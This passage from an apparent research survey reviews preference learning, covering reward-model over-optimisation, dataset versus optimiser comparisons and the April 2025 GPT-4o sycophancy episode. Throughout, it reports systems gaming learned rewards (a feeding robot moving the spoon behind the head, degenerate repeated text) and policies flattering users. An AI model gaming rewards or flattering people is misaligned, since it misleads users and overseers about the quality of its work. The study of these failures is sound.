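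In nearly all the recorded runs, the feeding robot approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have favoured a smaller distance between them. The two measures agree until the spoon reaches the mouth. Past that point the signed difference turns negative and keeps falling, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the data and spinning produced speeds the data never contained. All 52,326 pairs reused the same 324 runs, so the data covered less than the number of pairs suggests.

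Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. The reaching robot improved greatly when the reward model no longer received irrelevant inputs (joint angles and speeds). When a simulated person mislabelled under 3% of pairs, the resulting policies were far worse, although test accuracy was as high as before. In theory, such mistakes can reveal how large the reward gap between two options is, but here they made the learned reward less reliable.

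Missing information was another cause. When the reward model had no input for the food's location, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, succeeding 4% of the time instead of 97%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that input, so the reward model needed it more than the policy did. Some rewards were also too complicated to learn. Scratching, for example, requires touching a new spot each time without pressing too hard. More data and larger networks didn't help, but adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred sharply improved performance.

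The networks were small and the labellers were simulated. In a running task where the true reward depends mostly on forward speed, the reward learned from the larger datasets was roughly correct.

### Rewards that work for only one policy

A learned reward can be wrong even if the policy trained with it behaves well. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested learned rewards by freezing them and training a new policy from scratch. They call it a relearning failure when the new policy does badly.

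In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training gave a better first policy but a worse second one. With the longest training, most of the clips already showed successful behaviour, so the reward model had little data on how an untrained policy behaves. They suspect that it therefore guided such policies poorly. The Pong failure of 2017 had the opposite cause, because the reward predictor had been trained only on early play.

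Their other test used a small world with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first policy rarely left that room, so the comparisons included little about the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes scored the outer room too highly. Many new policies then earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first one. Averaging barely affected the first policy, so a developer who tested only that policy would have missed the difference.

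McKinney and colleagues argue that a method with this weakness has learned a policy and used the reward only as a training aid. A developer who needs one policy for one environment might accept that, but the weakness matters more to a developer who wants to reuse a reward model to train a stronger system. Both environments were simple. In the two-room world, longer training between comparisons did not noticeably worsen relearning.

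### How much optimisation is too much?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in language models without paying for human labels. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy.

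They used PPO and a simpler method called best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gain and β determines how quickly further optimisation reverses it. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

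Suppose α is 1, β is 0.25 and the gold score is measured in standard deviations. Taking the best of 6 answers gives a d of 0.98 and a gain of 0.74. The best of 150 gives a d of 2.0 and a gain of 1.0, which is the peak. The best of 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives a d of 3.2 and a gain of 0.66. This last case uses 10,000 times as many answers as the first and produces a smaller gain, although the proxy score rises throughout.

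Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the noise were independent of quality and both followed a bell curve, the gold score would still rise with the proxy score, but more slowly. With equal variances, it would rise by an average of half a point for each extra point on the proxy. The decline implies a worse kind of error, such as one that grows as the answers become more unusual.

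Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model the possible answers as having independent, normally distributed true scores, and prove that the gain over the original policy is at most

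σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true scores, K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. If K is small, the policy can't use everything in the data, and if K is large, the data can't support further gains. The best limit is therefore roughly log(pM), so doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising K by only about 0.7.

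Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The peak gold score rose in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and this term accounted for 97% to 99% of the score's variation. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels. The returns are small, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so the rule still needs to be tested with human labels and a policy that changes during training.

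### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, and built five reward models from each. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. The comparisons had left the scores of unfamiliar answers largely undetermined, so those scores depended on the random seed used in pretraining.

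The zero point can differ between reward models on every prompt, so the researchers added a term to the training loss that pushed the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Averaging the scores of reward models from different pretraining runs worked best. When this average was used to pick the best of many summaries, a larger reward model acting as judge scored the chosen summary above the supervised fine-tuned model's 90% of the time. The figure was 87% when the averaged reward models shared a pretraining run and 85% for a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, the judge's score often fell during heavy optimisation against a single reward model, but rarely during optimisation against an average across pretraining runs.

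Averaging the reward models' outputs did not fix mistakes that all the models shared. In one dataset, about 8% of the answers labellers preferred, and about 8% of those they rejected, were in list format. After training on the averaged reward, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors.

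Eisenstein and colleagues explain that averaging the scores of several reward models is good at revealing uncertainty about borderline cases, but the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when an output is far from the training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of reward models grows, the policy converges to the one that is best for their average score, which includes any bias they share.

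### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Policies trained with DPO also get worse with too much optimisation, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisers with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used three model sizes and seven strengths of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

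For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted these curves well when win rates replaced gold scores. Under loose constraints, the best policy often appeared after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated soonest, while the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. A correction for length changed the shape of the curve but did not prevent over-optimisation.

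The DPO loss does not determine how much probability a policy gives to answers outside the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain two contradictory judgements, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The loss is lowest when the policy has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B therefore has the same loss as one that almost always gives C, which no one has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible answers, so there are many policies with equally low loss. In a toy experiment with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

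DPO doesn't score new outputs during training, so it can't search for errors to exploit as RLHF does. But training on one preference pair also changes the model's answers to other prompts, and DPO doesn't check those answers. GPT-4's judgments are an imperfect measure of the resulting damage because language models have their own biases as judges.

### Length, style and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for common biases towards length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each answer, a language model wrote one version that exaggerated one of these features and another that removed it again, so that both had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models, all trained on the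 same public preference dataset.

The reward models gave the exaggerated version the higher score more than 60% of the time. Their rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models.

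The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained a list, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a mild tendency that became a strong one in the reward models. The reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of the test pairs, but people liked the lists too, and the models differed least from people on this feature. A developer who dislikes answers full of lists would therefore be objecting to the labellers' taste, which the reward model had learned fairly accurately.

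Language models used directly as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human labellers with such judges could therefore make sycophancy worse. The study covered only single questions in English, and its artificial rewrites may show features such as sycophancy more strongly than ordinary answers do.

### Agreement with the user

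A reward model can also learn sycophancy from people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites research on existing preference data in which people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. It warns that labellers who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and checking whether they agree won't reveal it.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how optimisation enlarges such a bias. At first, the effect depends on whether the original policy's answers that endorse the user's belief have a higher average reward than those that don't.

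The formula for the best KL-penalised policy shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a policy initially endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time, and endorsement adds 0.5 to the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means labellers choose the endorsing answer 62% of the time when everything else is equal. The best policy endorses the belief 41% of the time when β is 1, and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. A modest preference in the labels can therefore produce near-uniform behaviour even when the reward model has no error. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common and increased sycophancy in every configuration they considered.

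Other evidence suggests that preferences are not the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every saved stage of fully open training pipelines and found that it arose mainly in pretraining and SFT. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found that a chatbot trained with one reward model was only marginally more sycophantic than the model it started from. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reported that training on user feedback barely changed scores on two standard sycophancy tests.

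These findings are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' analysis, which predicts that preference training increases sycophancy only where agreement earns more reward. A policy may already be sycophantic from earlier training, and preference training can then increase the sycophancy, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on the reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The problem appeared in a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

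OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that their relative weights affect the result. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

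The checks before release failed too. None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, and the results of its other automatic tests looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The trial was a weak check on the new training signal because both depended on whether users liked the answers, so if people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well on both.

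This is OpenAI's early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company did not publish a comparison isolating the ratings' effect, so the episode is better evidence that such a signal can pass standard checks than of how much sycophancy the signal caused.

### Remedies and the decisions they add

One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes, so that people can mark down new exploits. This helped in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues added comparisons involving the latest policy's behaviour in each of 50 rounds of retraining. The reward model remained accurate, but the policy stayed poor. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies the same cycle for language models. The designer must decide how often to repeat the cycle and how to mix old outputs with new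 ones. McKinney and colleagues' results suggest that discarding early behaviour can damage the learned reward. New labels also won't correct a bias that the labellers share.

Another remedy is the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, though they warn that other settings might change this. Tien and colleagues instead penalised behaviour that a trained network recognised as unlike the comparison data. This failed at all four penalty strengths they tried, apparently because the policy exploited that network as well. A penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. The designer must choose its strength, and finding where quality peaks requires some measure of quality other than the reward model.

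Developers can also improve the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which an ordinary answer beat one with an exaggerated feature. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the new pairs pushed them too far the other way. Shapira and colleagues propose a direct penalty on agreement, calculated to stop sycophancy from rising while changing the policy as little as possible. Both corrections require someone to name the unwanted feature in advance and define it well enough to detect, so the designer is again writing part of the reward by hand.

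### Comparison with hand-written rewards

Many of these failures also occur with written rewards. The spinning robot arm and the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners both scored well without achieving the goal. A reward model that has no information about the food has the same gap as a driving reward that omits comfort. Weighting OpenAI's reward signals poses the same problem as weighting speed and safety in a self-driving car. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that such exploitation is a structural consequence of optimising imperfect objectives with capable models, and notes that it persists in both RLHF and direct methods despite attempts to prevent it.

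Learned rewards are harder to inspect, however. Knox and colleagues added up a few published numbers to show that seven driving rewards favoured a crash over staying parked. Nobody can do the same for a reward spread across billions of parameters. The usual substitute is to measure accuracy on held-out pairs, but this was above 92% for all three of the robots that failed. Learned rewards also depend more on chance, since two reward models trained on the same comparisons can disagree about new outputs because of their random seeds, whereas a written formula always gives the same score.

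Labellers' tastes are another new source of error. A designer is unlikely to write a formula that rewards a chatbot for flattery, but labellers can unintentionally introduce a preference for flattery into the data.

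## Does the preference dataset matter more than the optimiser?

A developer who trains a language model on preferences has to choose a dataset of pairs, an optimiser, a base model and sometimes a reward model. Finding out which choice matters most requires changing one at a time while holding the others fixed, but many comparisons change more than one. In the summarisation study where PPO did worse than DPO, for example, PPO also depended on a small reward model that DPO didn't need.

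The effect sizes must also be comparable. An experiment that tries fourteen datasets and two optimisers will tend to show a larger gap between datasets than between optimisers, even if both choices matter equally. If results follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the best and the worst is 1.1 standard deviations for two options and 3.4 for fourteen. One unusually bad option can also widen the gap. Most of the experiments below measure benchmark scores, which may not reflect a model's values.

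### Fourteen datasets and two optimisers

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the first broad attempt to separate these choices. They used DPO to train TÜLU 2, an SFT model with 13 billion parameters, separately on each of 14 preference datasets. They then ran 11 benchmarks in six categories (factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following) and averaged the category scores.

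TÜLU 2 averaged 56.8 before preference training. Afterwards, its average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, depending on the preference dataset. On five of the datasets, PPO beat DPO by an average of only 0.7 points. The researchers concluded that data quality matters most, followed by the optimiser, the reward model and the prompts used during PPO.

Two datasets account for about half of the 9.5-point range. Both came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Training on one cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and training on the other cut it to 58.1. Without these two datasets, the averages run from 56.2 to 61.0, a range of 4.8 points.

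The datasets also ranged in size from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs. Size doesn't explain the ranking, since a dataset of 9,270 pairs did as well as one of 158,530, but it has some effect. When Ivison and colleagues cut three of the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs for the comparison with PPO, DPO's average on them fell by 0.3 to 1.1 points, which is about as large as the difference between the optimisers.

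The comparison on five datasets is therefore the fairest test, because all but the Chatbot Arena set (20,465 pairs) were the same size.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

The datasets rank in the same order under both optimisers. The best and worst datasets are 6.3 points apart under either one, which is about nine times PPO's average lead over DPO. Having five datasets and only two optimisers would explain a ratio of about two. Without Chatbot Arena, the range is still 4.3 points under DPO and 4.9 under PPO.

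The optimiser had some large effects that don't show in these averages. On Nectar, switching from DPO to PPO raised coding by 6.6 points and reasoning by 5.4 but lowered truthfulness by 8.0, so the average barely changed. PPO's average safety advantage of 2.3 points came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where its policy scored 12.1 points higher than DPO's.

Preference datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and judges all at once. The closest to a clean comparison is between two versions of UltraFeedback that Ivison and colleagues tried. One used an overall score to pick the chosen answer, and the other used the average of separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Using the separate ratings raised the policy's average score from 60.3 to 61.0, as much as the average gain from switching to PPO.

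The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Llama 3, a newer base model with 8 billion parameters. With DPO on UltraFeedback, the average was 64.1, which was 3.1 points higher than with the older, larger model. PPO with a reward model of the same size added another 0.8 points.

### Better reward models, similar policies

PPO learns from preference pairs only through the reward model, so a better reward model should produce a better policy. Ivison and colleagues tested this with four reward models, which had either 13 billion or 70 billion parameters and were trained on either UltraFeedback alone or a mix of six datasets. They measured accuracy with RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, and then to train a policy with PPO.

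| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16, average | Trained policy, average | Trained policy, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The reward models' RewardBench scores differed by 18.8 points, but the average scores of the policies trained with them differed by 1.2. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst policy. The difference was larger in maths, where the policy trained with the larger UltraFeedback reward model scored 5 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, than the policy trained with the smaller one.

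*RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces a harder version of RewardBench, in which a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four in most categories. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 answers. The researchers also used 17 reward models to train policies by PPO, starting from an SFT model that averaged 54.1. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar results, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data.

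That levelling off held only when the reward model and the policy started from the same model. When the researchers paired a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct with a policy built on Tülu 3, the policy did much worse, even though the 8-billion-parameter versions of both come from the same pretrained model. Some reward models with top benchmark scores didn't improve the policy at all. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from prompts unlike those used in PPO. *RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to apply the recipe for a good reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished one.

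Part of the explanation is that benchmarks contain answers from many different models, whereas during training the reward model scores only the policy's own answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmark accuracy can be misleading if the two sets of answers differ substantially. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model could rank every pair correctly but give the policy's answers nearly identical scores, so training would only weakly favour the better answers.

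Labelling data with an accurate reward model can also produce a worse policy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues found that one reward model beat their language-model judge on the *RewardBench 2* test. But in early experiments, policies trained on the reward model's labels were significantly worse, so they used the language model to label their preference pairs. A more direct way to evaluate reward models is to compare the policies they produce. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes such a test, which cost limited to nine reward models. Each model labelled answers to the same 8,000 prompts, and people judged the resulting policies.

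### Twenty versions of the DPO loss

Many published alternatives to DPO change its loss function, for example by replacing the logarithm, dropping the reference model or giving certain pairs more weight. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared plain DPO with 19 alternatives on GSM8K. Every run started from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model, and each method had five runs with different random seeds.

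Plain DPO solved 49.8% of the problems on average. None of the alternatives did significantly better, and one, SimPO, did significantly worse, at 38.2%. Li concluded that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about 1 percentage point and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

This evidence doesn't support a figure as low as 1 point. The ORPO method averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, and DPOP averaged 3.9 more. Neither lead was statistically significant, because Li made 19 comparisons and rightly set a stricter threshold to avoid false positives. With only five runs each and this much variation between runs, ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass. Li also used each method's published default settings without tuning. The experiment gives no good reason to expect a gain from any particular variant, but it doesn't rule out a gain of several points.

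*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) compares several losses using the same preference dataset and Llama 3 model. The new method it proposes beat DPO by 0.55 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests, and by 3.7 points on Arena-Hard, a harder test of the same kind. Papers that propose a new loss often report gains of this size. The 0.55-point gain could easily come from chance or from tuning the new method more carefully than its rivals.

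### When rankings of optimisers change

Li also compared eight training methods, using models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The study involved about 240 runs, including the DPO variants and some smaller tests. The ranking at 7 billion parameters was nearly the reverse of the ranking at 1.5 billion. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for the five methods Li ran at both sizes.

| Method | 1.5B | 7B, strict marking | 7B, lenient marking |
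|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

The first two columns use strict marking, which accepts an answer only in the expected format, and there SimPO goes from last place to first. Under lenient marking, which also accepts other formats, it comes fourth at the larger size, so its first place was largely due to formatting. SFT drops from first to last under both kinds of marking, so formatting does not fully explain the change in ranking.

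Chance may explain some of the smaller gaps. Li found that a software bug had made repeated runs identical, then reran the smaller models with the bug fixed. The results at 7 billion parameters come from before the fix, so their repeated runs don't show how much scores vary by chance. Two corrected runs of DPO at 3 billion parameters scored 12.4% and 16.5%, a difference larger than SimPO's lead over DPO at 7 billion.

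At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K. The same policies were only 0.54 points apart on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.47 points apart on three tests of general reasoning. Li takes this as evidence that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. But the general tests could hardly have shown a difference between methods, because training barely changed the scores. The untrained model averaged 59.3% on them, and the trained ones averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%. Training on a broader set of prompts might have left more room for the methods to differ.

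Li ranks model size as the largest influence on performance, at about 50 points, and the loss function as the smallest, at about 1. The 50 points mostly reflect what the models could do before Li's training, when accuracy was 19.6% for the smallest model and 75.8% for the largest. Preference data doesn't appear in the ranking because Li never varied it. The experiments used one model family and training problems from one benchmark, so they show how much the method can matter on that task, but not whether data would matter more.

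### Seventeen algorithms and one reward model

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) also held the data fixed but ran far more experiments. They tested 17 algorithms in over 3,500 runs, each with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For every algorithm, they tried three values of each of three settings and kept the best run. A larger Gemma model then judged whether the policy's outputs were better than the SFT model's.

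Win rates on Reddit summaries ranged from 35% to 75%. The lowest was for deep Q-networks, an older method that developers rarely use to train chatbots. The algorithms that the paper recommends had win rates between 68% and 75%. But one of these, IPO, fell from 69% on summaries to 51% on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, so its good result on the first task was a poor guide to its result on the second.

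Spangher and colleagues found that DPO had a win rate of 69% on both datasets, while PPO had 58% on summaries and 59% on the other dataset. Ivison and colleagues had found a small advantage for PPO, but the two studies used different models and settings, and Spangher and colleagues ran a version of DPO that collects new preferences during training. Their win rates are also imprecise. They estimated that the judge was right about 70% of the time, and with 200 prompts, sampling error alone could account for a difference of up to about 9 points between two win rates.

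Some runs earned high rewards for useless output. In one, the policy answered a request for a summary by repeating the fragment "increa" dozens of times. An algorithm's ranking in a study like this partly reflects how much it exploits a particular reward model, so a better reward model could change the order.

### How long training lasts

The effect of the training objective can grow with the amount of training. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless material, such as maths problems and legal questions, then measured how often jailbreak prompts succeeded. They compared SFT, DPO, ORPO and SFT with a KL penalty. They also tested two methods that alter the prompts. One adds a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour, and the other, inoculation prompting, explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some training examples.

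After training on 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the six objectives left models about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks. Differences became clear from 200,000 tokens onwards. In the maths experiment with Llama 3.1, vulnerability rose fastest under SFT and DPO. After 800,000 tokens, the model trained with ORPO was slightly safer than the one trained with inoculation prompting, but much worse at maths. Jailbreaks succeeded against it 8.7% of the time, compared with 9.3%, and it solved 60.0% of the maths problems, compared with 73.5%.

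This result supports the idea that a short experiment can underestimate the optimiser's importance, because every method starts from the same model and has had little time to move away from it. The evidence for particular methods is weaker. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the data as fixed, but DPO and ORPO also learned from unsafe answers marked as rejected, which SFT never saw. In the maths experiment, jailbreak success averaged over all training lengths ranged from 6.8% for ORPO to 11.5% for the KL-penalised model, although the paper describes the KL penalty as protective. On the other three datasets, the averages were too close to distinguish.

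### Are fresh answers part of the optimiser or the data?

The strongest recent case for the optimiser comes from online methods, which train on new answers from the policy. Plain DPO is offline because it trains on a fixed set of pairs collected in advance. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites eight studies in which online preference methods significantly outperformed offline ones. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning appears necessary to get the most out of a language model.

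The latter paper compares PPO with DPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, with GPT-4 as the judge. PPO won 42 comparisons, DPO won 30 and 28 were ties. If those figures come from 100 prompts, two equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

Li found a larger advantage for an online method. SGRPO, which samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, reached 58.0% on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, 8.9 points more than DPO. But the methods learned from different information. SFT imitated correct reference solutions, and DPO learned from pairs of answers that the model had generated. Li doesn't specify SGRPO's reward but attributes its success to the correct solutions it generated, which suggests a reward for correct answers. If so, the 8.9-point difference reflects both the optimiser and a verifiable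 reward. Li also didn't test SGRPO on the larger models.

Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, investigated why repeated rounds of DPO on fresh answers work better than a single round on old pairs. The repeated version needs a separate preference model to label the new answers, and Zhang found in controlled experiments that this model was a key reason for the advantage. Zhang then designed an offline method that also learns from a separate preference model. It performed about as well as the repeated version and cut training time by about 42%.

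Supporters of online methods can argue that sampling fresh answers is part of what the optimiser does, so the optimiser should get credit for the benefits. That is reasonable for a developer choosing between complete systems. But each fresh answer also needs a label or a score, and the model or check that provides it affects what the policy learns. An experiment can separate the effects of the optimiser and the feedback only by giving the offline method access to the same source of feedback, as Zhang did. PPO's lead in the experiments by Ivison and colleagues was much smaller, but it comes closer to a pure effect of the optimiser because both methods started with the same labelled pairs.

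### Varying the pairs and the optimiser

Melikidze and colleagues offer the most useful recent evidence, because they varied both the preference pairs and the optimiser while using a single base model, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models and tried nine rules for choosing which two to pair. A large language model judged most of the pairs. The prompts stayed the same, so the datasets differed less than the public ones that Ivison and colleagues compared.

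DPO training raised the average score on four benchmarks by 1.6 to 13.7 points, depending on which of nine pairing rules the researchers used. They also ran three optimisers five times each, apparently on UltraFeedback's original pairs. DPO gained 3.5 points on average, SimPO 9.5 and IPO 10.6. The gains therefore differed by up to 12.1 points between pairing rules and up to 7.1 between optimisers. This is weak evidence that the pairs mattered more, because the researchers tested nine rules but only three optimisers.

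The pattern is clearer on individual benchmarks. The table gives the range of gains in points, first on AlpacaEval 2 and then averaged over the other three benchmarks, which test maths, instruction following and truthfulness.

| What changed | AlpacaEval 2 | Other three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing rule (nine rules, all with DPO) | 2.0 to 31.6 | 1.3 to 8.3 |
| Optimiser (DPO, SimPO or IPO) | 2.8 to 30.4 | 3.7 to 4.1 |

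Changing the preference pairs affected AlpacaEval 2 scores about as much as changing the optimiser did. On the other benchmarks, changing the pairs still made a difference, but changing the optimiser made almost none. The optimiser could therefore seem very important in a study that relied on a language model to judge chat answers, as AlpacaEval 2 does, and nearly irrelevant in one that used only the other benchmarks.

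Of the other three benchmarks, the pairs mostly affected truthfulness, where the gains ranged from 0.6 to 15.0 points. Ivison and colleagues similarly found that truthfulness varied by 14.6 points across their 14 datasets, while factual knowledge varied by only 1 point.

The best pairs also depend on the optimiser. With DPO, the highest average score came from pairs built with Olmo 3's rule, which labels a large model's answer as preferred over a small one's. The same pairs did much worse with IPO and SimPO. Randomly chosen pairs gave poor results with DPO but good ones with IPO and SimPO, if there were enough of them. The five public datasets ranked in the same order under DPO and PPO, so changing the optimiser doesn't always change which data is best.

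The pairs from the Olmo 3 rule were also the worst of the nine for training a reward model. A developer who tested that dataset only with DPO would think it excellent, but it would do poorly in RLHF.

### Which effects can be compared

The table collects the main results. Each effect is the difference between the best and worst option, in points, unless it says otherwise.

| Factor | Effect | Measure | Study |
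|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset (14, with DPO) | 9.5, or 4.8 without Chatbot Arena | Average of six categories | Ivison and colleagues |
| Dataset (5, mostly of equal size) | 6.3 with either optimiser | Average of six categories | Ivison and colleagues |
| PPO instead of DPO | 0.1 to 1.2, depending on the dataset | Average of six categories | Ivison and colleagues |
| Reward model (4, with PPO) | 1.2 | Average of six categories | Ivison and colleagues |
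| Pairing rule (9, with DPO) | 12.1, or 7.0 without AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four benchmarks | Melikidze and colleagues |
| Optimiser (3) | 7.1, or 0.4 without AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four benchmarks | Melikidze and colleagues |
| Training method (5, at 1.5B) | 19.3 | GSM8K | Li |
| Training method (5, at 1.5B) | 0.5 | MATH | Li |
| Model size (0.5B to 7B, with DPO) | 49.9 | GSM8K | Li |
| Algorithm (17) | Win rates from 35% to 75% | Summaries, compared with SFT | Spangher and colleagues |
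| Objective (6) | 4.7 | Jailbreak success after maths training | Vennemeyer and colleagues |

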